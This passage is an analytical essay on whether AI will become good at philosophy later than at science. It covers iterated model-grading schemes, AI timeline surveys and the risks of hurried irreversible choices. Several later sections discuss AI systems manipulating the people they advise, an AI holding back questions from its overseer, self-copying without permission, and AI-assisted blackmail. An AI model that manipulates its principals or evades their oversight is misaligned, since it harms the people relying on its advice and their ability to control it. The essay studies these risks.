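Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Bentham's Bulldog proposes repeating a similar step many times. Human philosophers would first grade models on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train models that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

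The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work many people can recognise as very good even though they couldn't match it. The assumption is plausible when the work is only slightly better than what the grader could write. But Parfit's reputation also rests on decades of discussion among experts, whereas a grader has to judge each essay quickly during a model's training.

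Errors could build up over the rounds. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the grades the previous generation would have given, and each generation's new disagreements are random. After n generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' grades is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 after five generations and 0.35 after ten. Some of the disagreement would be welcome, because a better philosopher should sometimes disagree with a worse one. But the correlations would be the same whether the models were improving or their standards were drifting at random.

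If the first philosophers shared a bias, it would be worse than random drift, because the models might learn both to satisfy it and to reward it. Each generation could then give it a little more weight than the last.

Smaller steps between generations would make each judgement easier. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and others, who tested oversight in four games and found that it succeeded less often in all of them as the supervised system became stronger. But smaller steps also mean more generations, which would take more time and give errors more chances to build up. If each generation took four months, ten would take more than three years, and machines might surpass people in several sciences during that time.

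Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. But all the ladders could inherit the same mistakes from the same philosophers and texts. He also admits that the ladders might never converge. A perfect utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, might be as good a philosopher as a perfect follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results.

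Researchers could partly test the plan in mathematics by hiding the answer key, letting each generation of models grade the next, and then checking the grades against the key to see after how many rounds they stopped being accurate. If the plan failed there, researchers would have little reason to trust it in ethics. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because mathematicians' first judgements are probably a better starting point than moral philosophers'.

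### Carl Shulman's proposal

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI. Developers would build several very capable systems that follow different rules of reasoning. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases and another on simple general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the systems that did best philosophical questions.

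This plan avoids asking anyone to grade philosophy. It assumes instead that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on the others. An invented example shows how this could fail. Suppose two systems score theories with the formula

score = 10 × measurements explained − 2 × exceptions needed + w × intuitions matched

and choose the theory with the higher score. System A gives intuitions a weight of w = 1, and System B gives them a weight of w = 5. The systems first have to say whether a whirled ball, once released, flies straight or keeps curving, as many people wrongly expect. Then they have to say what the surgeon should do.

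| Theory | Measurements explained | Exceptions needed | Intuitions matched | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball flies straight | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The ball keeps curving | 2 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 25 |
| Always save the most lives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the most lives, except by killing | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Both systems answer the physics question correctly, but A tells the surgeon to kill the visitor and B tells him not to. A thousand similar physics questions wouldn't distinguish them, because any value of w below 80 gives the right answer about the ball. The answer about the surgeon depends on whether w is above or below 2.

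Developers could look for checkable questions on which the weight given to intuition matters more. For example, they could ask the systems to guess whether a mathematical conjecture is true before anyone has proved it, when there is little evidence apart from mathematicians' hunches. If B did better, that would show intuitions deserve some weight in mathematics, but it would be much weaker evidence about intuitions on killing, which have a different origin.

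Bentham's Bulldog accepts that different subjects may need different ways of reasoning, and that the best rules may not correct wrong moral intuitions. He suggests combining the views of the best systems so that no one system's quirks decide the answer. But in the example, A and B would cancel each other out.

Even if the plan worked perfectly, AI would automate philosophy only after much of science, because developers can't find out which rules work best on hard scientific questions until they have systems that can answer those questions.

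### The 2024 essay competition

These proposals try to reward good philosophy without first defining it, but some researchers have tried to define it. In 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran an essay competition on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* announced $25,000 in prizes, and AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reported 90 entries.

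Among the winners, Gabriel Recchia suggested collecting examples of useful skills, such as spotting errors and misleading statements, and training models on them. Chris Leong compared several ways of training a wise AI and preferred to have it imitate people whom its developers consider wise. The difficulty then lies in choosing those people. Oscar Delaney tentatively opposed making AIs wise at all, because wise intuitions are hard to justify and he preferred systems whose reasoning people can check.

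In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl doubted that the models of 2024 could produce interesting philosophy on their own, so he had them organise other people's. His programs went through 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, found 6,059 distinct positions and recorded which papers argued for or against each one. He used this to map the field. Such a map could improve rubrics, because a judge could check an essay against objections philosophers have already published.

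The most ambitious winning essay, Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, defines philosophical reasoning as finding good ways to divide a subject into parts that people can study separately. Chemists, for example, describe the world in terms of atoms, molecules and reactions. A good set of concepts is compact, makes accurate predictions and works for nearly everything in its subject. Phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were once supposed to release, failed because it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

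Ruthenis borrows a mathematical test from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the details of a system, and let H be a summary of it. The summary is good if, once someone knows it, the details tell them nothing more about one another:

P(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ if H) = P(L₁ if H) × P(L₂ if H) × … × P(Lₙ if H)

Suppose L₁ and L₂ are the speeds of two points on the rim of a spinning gear. Someone who doesn't know how fast the gear is turning can learn a lot about one speed from the other. Once they know the gear's size and rate of rotation, they can learn almost nothing more about one speed from the other.

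Ruthenis offers this only as a tentative definition, but it suggests a training method. Developers could give a model data about many systems, ask it for a short list of concepts, and reward it if those concepts pass the test and predict what happens in new systems. A computer could do the checking, so this would be close to an answer key for one kind of philosophical work.

It would probably cover only a small part of philosophy. Bradford Saad, a philosopher who helped judge the competition, thought the definition captured at best a fairly narrow aspect of the subject. Another judge, David Manley of the University of Michigan, pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for the best basic concepts. He thought a question belongs to the philosophy of physics rather than physics when no observation could settle it. If he is right, a reward for accurate predictions would train models to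 do the part of this work that scientists already do.

Ethics is harder still. Ruthenis treats people's moral feelings as the data and looks for the values that best summarise them. But he accepts that someone has to decide which feelings to include, for instance whether to leave out violent impulses. Even if a model summarised the remaining feelings perfectly, that wouldn't show whether people had left out the right ones.

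## How an assumed order enters forecasts

AI Impacts, which ran the essay competition on automating philosophy, is better known for its surveys of when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people. Katja Grace, who leads the group, has run four rounds since 2016. A forecast of when machines will do everything better than people depends on the field in which people stay ahead longest, even if the forecaster never names it.

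### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which asked researchers about particular tasks and jobs. The 2023 round included two questions about mathematics, and VentureBeat gives the answers as 22 and 27 years. The table lists predictions from both rounds by date.

| Task | Round | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
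| Translating languages | 2016 | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2016 | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2016 | 2031 |
| Proving theorems that a top journal would publish | 2023 | 2045 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 |
| Solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 |

Machine translation arrived roughly on time, and machine-written school essays arrived a few years early. Mathematics came much earlier than expected. Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis three years after the 2023 survey instead of the forecast 27, although Alpöge steered Claude towards it. The forecast order was also wrong, since a Millennium Prize Problem was solved before machines could replace shop assistants. Moravec was closer on the order, because he placed theorem proving in the foothills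 of his landscape.

None of the predictions in the table is clearly overdue yet. The next date is 2027, for truck driving, and a system that could drive only certain routes in good weather would not fulfil that prediction.

The 2023 respondents also gave machines at least a 50 per cent chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. The agents that Chen and colleagues used were already doing this in 2026. Fine-tuning is only a small part of the work of an AI researcher, an occupation the survey also covered.

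The surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the respondents gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Oddly, this is three years before their date for solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Both dates could be right, because a machine could be better than people at everything people do and still fail at a problem that has defeated everyone. The more likely explanation is that few respondents compared the two questions.

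The date moved to 2042 in the latest survey round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the result in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before any machine had won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers only people who had published at leading AI venues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish less at those venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

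Grace and her colleagues have reported no dates for philosophy as a task or occupation. Philosophy still counts towards high-level machine intelligence, because "every task" includes writing a good philosophy paper, but nobody knows how many respondents thought of that.

### Why occupations get later dates than tasks

In each round, some respondents said when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their dates were much later.

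| Round | Every task, 50 per cent chance | Every occupation, 50 per cent chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

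According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the occupation question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless treats the question as partly about deployment, which can take decades after a machine becomes capable. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and pictured a world without human workers, which is harder to imagine than a capable machine.

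The order of the questions may explain more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured a judge or a priest will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task", which could explain why the occupation answers are later. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large, though they suspect the different definitions and wording contributed.

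In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether the researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people to make so little difference for generations, even while it was doing the AI research. This is a fair question about the averages, but different people answered the two survey questions, so perhaps no individual held both views.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2035. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). These judgements matter most for distant dates, where the curve may extend well beyond the respondent's answers. A difference of five years between two survey rounds is therefore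 weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks.

### How the last field sets the date

Suppose the chances that machines will surpass people by 2040 are 0.9 in mathematics, 0.7 in laboratory biology and 0.4 in philosophy. If the three fields are independent, the chance for all of them is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252,

or about 25 per cent. Nobody who gave these three estimates could consistently give more than 0.4 for all three, because machines can't have surpassed people in every field without having done so in philosophy.

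Without independence, the probability that machines surpass people in all three fields could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. It is 0.4 if machines surpass philosophers only in futures where they have already surpassed mathematicians and biologists. It could be 0 because the chances that people stay ahead in each field are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These add up to 1, so people could stay ahead in exactly one field in every future. That would require an odd world, perhaps one where developers had the resources to master only two of the three.

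An assumed order affects the forecast even when the estimate for each field stays the same. A forecaster who is certain that philosophy comes last should give a 40 per cent chance that machines will surpass people in all three fields, while one who thinks the fields are unrelated should give 25 per cent. The fields are probably partly related, since they all benefit from faster chips and better training methods but have different obstacles.

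Adding fields also makes the date later. Suppose machines are equally likely to surpass people in a given field at any time between 2030 and 2050, so the median date for that field is 2040. For n independent fields, the chance that machines have surpassed people in all of them is xⁿ, where x is the fraction of the twenty years that has passed. This chance reaches one half, which marks the median date, in about 2046 for three fields and 2049 for ten. If machines always surpassed people in all ten fields at the same time, the median would still be 2040.

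Forecasters can avoid the problem by allowing exceptions. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2034. Philosophers make up far less than a tenth of knowledge workers, so AI could meet this definition and be bad at philosophy.

If survey respondents thought hard about which field machines would master last, their dates should be much earlier when the question allows exceptions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2060, almost exactly the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about every task. The surveys differed in other ways, but the similarity suggests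 that respondents were estimating when AI would become generally impressive rather than looking for the hardest remaining task.

### Forecasts with different orders

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, sets out an explicit order. In the model, machines first automate coding, with an "automated coder" that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The next step is a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them. That researcher then helps to build AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough", and any forecast about philosophy would depend on that conversion.

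In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates for an automated coder of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029 respectively. One of their methods uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that this factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would require a factor of 20. The calculation is

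months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21,

which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the answer would be late 2027. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and nobody has seen how programmers work when AI makes them 20 times as fast.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, there had been less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 so soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly,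 There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In June 2026 the institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Its definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Philosophy is such an occupation, and slow progress in that or any other single discipline could delay the AGI date.

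These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so combining the two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. The date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not must therefore be after 2050. The question also depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. They might all accept that a machine is better than most accountants and still argue for years about whether it is better than most philosophers.

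These experts may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. But those tests have answer keys, so the mistake is better evidence about forecasts for mathematics than about forecasts for whichever field AI surpasses people in last.

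In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second milestone has additional requirements, such as assembling a model car from instructions and answering exam questions in many subjects. Those subjects include philosophy, but choosing the right answer from four options is very different from surpassing philosophers.

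| Forecast | Standard | Date | Must machines be good at philosophy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest survey of AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50 per cent by 2042 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 50 per cent by 2034 | No |
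| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A short list of tests | August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | A longer list of tests | October 2032 | Only at exam questions |
| Lifland and colleagues | All AI research | Probably 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | Probably, but "virtually" allows exceptions |

Some of these forecasters could agree on how fast AI is improving and still give dates twenty years apart. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers is an extreme case. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent said that AGI already existed under a definition that required only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

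### Does AI research bring the other fields along?

Besides using different definitions, forecasters disagree about how soon other fields will follow AI research. Lifland and his colleagues expect machines to master AI research in 2027, and put the chance that machines will master the rest of white-collar work before that year ends at up to 65 per cent. Lifland's group must therefore think it quite likely that other fields will follow within months. Many people who agree that machines will master AI research early expect the other fields to take far longer.

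The best reason to expect automation to spread rapidly from AI research is that AI research produces the systems that work in every other field. An automated researcher that had never learned philosophy could invent a training method that needs much less feedback, which developers could then use for philosophy. We know such learning is possible because people do it. A philosophy student becomes competent after reading some books, arguing with friends and getting comments on a few dozen essays, whereas reinforcement learning may use more than a million marked answers. If automated researchers found out how to train a machine as efficiently, the lack of an answer key in philosophy would matter much less.

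Erdil and Barnett give reasons to expect a slower spread. Erdil accepts that technology depends on mathematics, but says mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone wouldn't produce a flood of inventions. He also thinks models have improved far more slowly at carrying out plans and adapting to changed circumstances than at mathematics. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do any job that people can do remotely in about 30 years, down from his 2023 estimate of 40, and he admits he was too pessimistic about mathematics. His forecast deserves less weight after the results of 2026, but those results came mostly from mathematics and programming, where he already thought progress was fast.

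Besides bottlenecks, the need for reliable feedback could slow the spread of automation to philosophy. Automated researchers would still need some way to score a machine's philosophy, and even an efficient learning method learns the wrong thing if the feedback is wrong. Philosophy teachers may pass on their mistakes along with their skill, and a machine that learns as efficiently as their students could inherit both.

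The disagreement is therefore largely about whether better learning methods can make up for poor feedback. They probably can to some extent, because people learn from poor feedback. But people don't learn from it well enough to settle disputes like that over Newcomb's problem.

In Benjamin Jones's model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A new AI system could therefore transform software design while barely affecting cancer treatment. It might do most of the tasks in philosophy and still have little effect if nobody could tell which of its arguments were good.

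Experts disagree even about how much automation would speed up AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI progress would soon triple in speed, fitting six years of progress, as from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so they still thought it unlikely. METR's later range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, just reaches a tripling at its upper end, which is some evidence that they were too sceptical.

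Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have motives to believe that their work will change the world. The AI Impacts surveys might have given earlier dates if their samples had included more of these staff.

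If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were spreading evenly, scores on judging philosophical arguments should also have started to rise faster. Yet scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index rose at a roughly steady rate from late 2024 to August 2026. This is only slight evidence that the acceleration is spreading slowly, because points on the two scales aren't comparable and much of the acceleration may have come after August. Scores also tend to flatten near a test's ceiling, so a steady rise could hide some acceleration.

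## What follows if science runs ahead of philosophy

If machines surpass philosophers five years after they surpass scientists, the harm done by the delay will depend on whether the philosophical questions can wait. Wei Dai thinks many of them can't. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future probably requires right answers to many questions that people find very hard. The danger is that fast technical progress will force people to make choices that depend on those answers, some of them irreversible, before they have the answers.

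### A century of choices in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. At that rate, if philosophy lagged five years behind science, fifty ordinary years' worth of new technology would arrive in the meantime.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the twentieth century replayed at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier than the one his brother made. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be like living at the normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

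This argument would apply even if machines were good at philosophy, because people and institutions would be slow to use their advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with ethics and strategy before the fast period ends. If philosophical ability arrives late, people will have to make the same hurried decisions without that help.

Settling space may be the biggest of these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft could reach about ten billion galaxies, and that launching a one-kilogram probe to each at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. They think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, so whoever arrived first might keep it forever. If only total wellbeing matters, filling the galaxies with copies of the happiest possible life would be an excellent outcome, but on MacAskill's saturation view it would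 waste almost all of their potential value, because each further copy adds less. People who later changed their minds might be unable to take the galaxies back.

The moral status of AIs raises questions that no legal system has had to answer. If a digital mind can split into copies, and its owner can restore it from an old backup, it is unclear what counts as its death. A rule of one vote per running copy would give most of the power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. Asking the minds whether they have feelings may not help much, because companies will want some products to act as if they do and others to deny it.

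People may also learn to rewrite their own values. A religious believer could alter his brain so that he never doubts again, and then do the same to his children. If his beliefs were wrong, he would no longer be able to find out.

Bargaining depends on decision theory. Advanced AI might let countries make commitments they can't break, including commitments to carry out threats. In a hypothetical example, an AI that is threatened can give up something worth 10, or refuse and lose 100 when the other side carries out the threat. If its rivals know that it gives in, they will threaten it and it will lose 10. If they know that it refuses, most will leave it alone, but one may still threaten it, with probability q. An AI that refuses therefore loses 100q on average, which is less than 10 if q is below 0.1.

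But once a threat has arrived, giving in means losing 10 and refusing means losing 100. The case for refusing anyway resembles the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since in both an agent does better if others expect it to pass up an immediate gain. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and an AI might have to act on one of the answers within seconds.

### An AI with nobody to ask

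Wei Dai often imagines a superintelligent AI that is otherwise aligned and sincerely tries to serve its user, but faces several of these choices at once. Events are moving very quickly by human standards, and the AI must decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself using the latest advances and how to treat other AIs. It could ask its user, but the user may be bad at philosophy. It could predict what the user would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but it may not be able to do so accurately. Wei Dai fears that the universe could lose most of its potential value, quickly or gradually, because of the AI's mistakes.

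The AI in this example is very good at most things but poor at predicting what a person would think on reflection. That combination is possible if AI becomes good at philosophy late, but unlikely if philosophical skill is a by-product of general intelligence. The example also assumes that people have let an AI make these decisions. Some optimists expect an aligned AI to be an assistant with no philosophical views of its own to act on. People would then keep control, but they would have to answer the philosophical questions themselves, at a pace set by the machines.

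Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Technology already moves faster than philosophy, and he questioned whether AI would make the gap grow any faster. He suspected it might do the opposite, because people are only just capable of philosophy and machines could have more room to improve on them there than in technology. He called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Wei Dai replied that developers will put more effort into technical ability because customers want it.

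Shah's question is the right one for deciding whether AI is to blame, but the gap between philosophy and technology could be dangerous even if AI sped up philosophy more than technology. Suppose technology becomes ten times as fast, while philosophy goes from a tenth of technology's speed to a fifth. Philosophy is then twenty times as fast as it was, but the distance between the two grows almost nine times as fast as before.

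### Bostrom's advice to wait

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to give the opposite advice. He suggests that some of the best thinkers should leave the eternal questions to more competent successors and work instead on making sure those successors exist. The successors could be machines or people with enhanced minds.

His reason is that a discovery moves information to an earlier date, so its value is the value of having that information sooner. If a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved six years later, and nobody has an important use for it in those six years, the mathematician might have done more good by working on something else. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) expected this argument to anger his colleagues but found it wise and balanced. The best objection he could think of was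 that mathematics is valuable partly because ordinary humans do it, but this didn't convince him.

The advice has held up well for mathematics so far, but it assumes that the successors will be good at a subject before anyone urgently needs the answers. Suppose that machines will be able to answer philosophical questions reliably from 2040. Probably no important decision before then depends on whether numbers exist independently of minds, so philosophers lose little by waiting. But if companies are running billions of copies of a possibly conscious program by 2032, finding out in 2031 whether it can suffer could prevent eight years of cruelty, or eight years of sacrifices for something that feels nothing. If machines could answer that question from 2030, the human work needed to answer it by 2031 would be worth very little.

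In *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace summarizes the rule in Bostrom's chapter as working on time-sensitive problems instead of timeless ones. The longer machines take to become good at philosophy, the greater the number of philosophical problems that are time-sensitive, so the same rule can have different implications. Bostrom accepted that some philosophy bears on humanity's survival and shouldn't wait.

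People might also see a machine that has proved famous theorems as a competent successor, and hand it the eternal questions of philosophy along with mathematical problems. If its philosophical ability lagged, they would be delegating those questions to a mind no better at them than their own.

Haggstrom describes a puzzle that makes the advice harder to follow. Two groups announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. He supposes that if neither group had worked on it, the proof would have taken another ten years. By Bostrom's measure, each group's work was worthless, because the other group would have delivered the proof that day, yet together they brought the proof forward by a decade. If every philosopher decided that somebody else would answer the question about suffering programs in time, nobody might answer it.

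MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some opportunities disappear before superintelligence can help with them. Today the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one country had won, it would no longer have that reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and the last major agreement on the use of outer space has been in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. If a philosophical answer should shape such a treaty, it has to come before the negotiators finish.

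### How much philosophy has to be right

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires right answers to many philosophical questions, but he denies that people need them all now. People get philosophy wrong all the time, and society continues. They may be wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person. Some of these mistakes do great harm, but he thinks a mistake threatens humanity's whole future only if it puts people more or less permanently on the wrong path.

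He also thinks the features that make a case hard often make it matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But the pattern lacks much of what she values in animals and plants, so she needn't care as much about the answer.

This works well for "life" but less well for suffering. A conscious program would be a hard case because it would be made of silicon and could be copied, but neither fact implies that its pain would be mild. The hardest cases of suffering could also be the most numerous.

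Carlsmith's third point is that a safe AI can often stop and ask its developers when it meets a question it can't answer. It doesn't need a theory of ethics to know that they don't want it to kill people or copy itself onto other computers without permission. He therefore suggests first building AIs that reliably avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to work out how to build AIs that people can trust with subtler questions. Under this plan, policy on settling space could wait, as long as nobody sent the probes in the meantime.

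### When asking is part of the problem

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main exception. He thinks people care deeply about the difference between persuasion and manipulation, and that a world in which AIs systematically manipulated everyone would be a permanent catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but philosophers have no good account of what counts as manipulation in less clear cases, such as emotional rhetoric.

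An AI advising a minister on whether to sign a treaty might be able to predict that she will sign if it describes the benefits first and refuse if it begins with the risks. It would have to choose some order, so it couldn't avoid influencing her. It could explain the problem and ask which order she prefers, but it could also predict how each way of asking would affect her reply. A human adviser can also predict her reactions, but not nearly as well.

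Asking may also fail simply because there is no time or because the situation is too complicated to explain, for instance if a person is dealing with a million bots at once through a data structure that no human understands.

Influence isn't always bad. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work suggests that the model succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts, which seems a respectful way to change someone's mind. But a superintelligence could choose among thousands of true facts and predict the effect of each selection, so requiring it to say only true things wouldn't be enough to prevent harmful influence.

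Shah suggested that an AI could hold back questions that might corrupt its overseer until the two had worked out a theory of such corruption. This would be sensible if they had time and could keep the rest of their conversation harmless. Carlsmith doubts that people can postpone the problem, because they will probably be relying on AIs capable of manipulating them while they research how to prevent manipulation. If he is right, at least one philosophical problem has to be solved early, and an AI that is good only at science won't solve it.

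### Changing the order

One response is to make machines better at philosophy sooner. Researchers have begun to test training methods for this. Carlsmith also wants examples of philosophy in practice, where someone has to decide mid-task how a principle applies to an unfamiliar case. An adviser deciding what to tell a minister would be a better example than a journal article on manipulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful abilities even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable, because so much AI labour would be available in those months.

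Another response is to improve human judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose AI tools that check arguments as people make them, forecast the effects of policies and tutor politicians on the most important issues. When they wrote in 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models. Better access wouldn't be enough if officials ignored advice they disliked, as they often do with human experts. An AI could earn their trust through accurate forecasts, but it could still be wrong about ethics.

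Wei Dai also wants AIs to have better strategic judgement. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he worried that once AIs surpassed people in most areas but lagged in philosophy, it would be too late to stop. He later saw a narrow possibility of stopping even then, if the AIs themselves realise they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause. He expects AIs to lack this kind of strategic competence by default too, but thinks this may be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

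The obvious objection is that strategic skill would also help people who want power. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "super-strategy", in which an AI helps its user play rivals off against each other, exploit loopholes and find material for blackmail. Better philosophy could also help a manipulator, but strategic skill is much easier to misuse. One suggested compromise is to build tools that help groups think strategically, instead of AIs that do it for them. This would keep people involved, but a tool that helps a parliament anticipate a coup could also help the plotters predict how the parliament would respond. Developers would still have to decide who could use such tools and for what.

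The last option is to slow everything else down. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* argued that the ideal policy would be to slow all scientific progress until philosophy caught up. That would delay cures as well as weapons, and no government could impose it on the whole world. Wei Dai's list of ways things could go well includes a halt after AI arrives but before people settle space, to spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy. He thinks they would probably need at least a hundred years.

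MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a more modest version, an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without wide approval. This wouldn't delay medicine or most other technology, and it would leave the decision about settlement open until people had better advice. But a country that broke the agreement might gain an irreversible lead.

They also suggest starting the fast period earlier, so that progress is spread over more years and is slower at its peak. This would give human institutions more time to react. But if machines learn science from the first year and philosophy only after somebody invents a new way to train them, an earlier start could lengthen the time that science is ahead.
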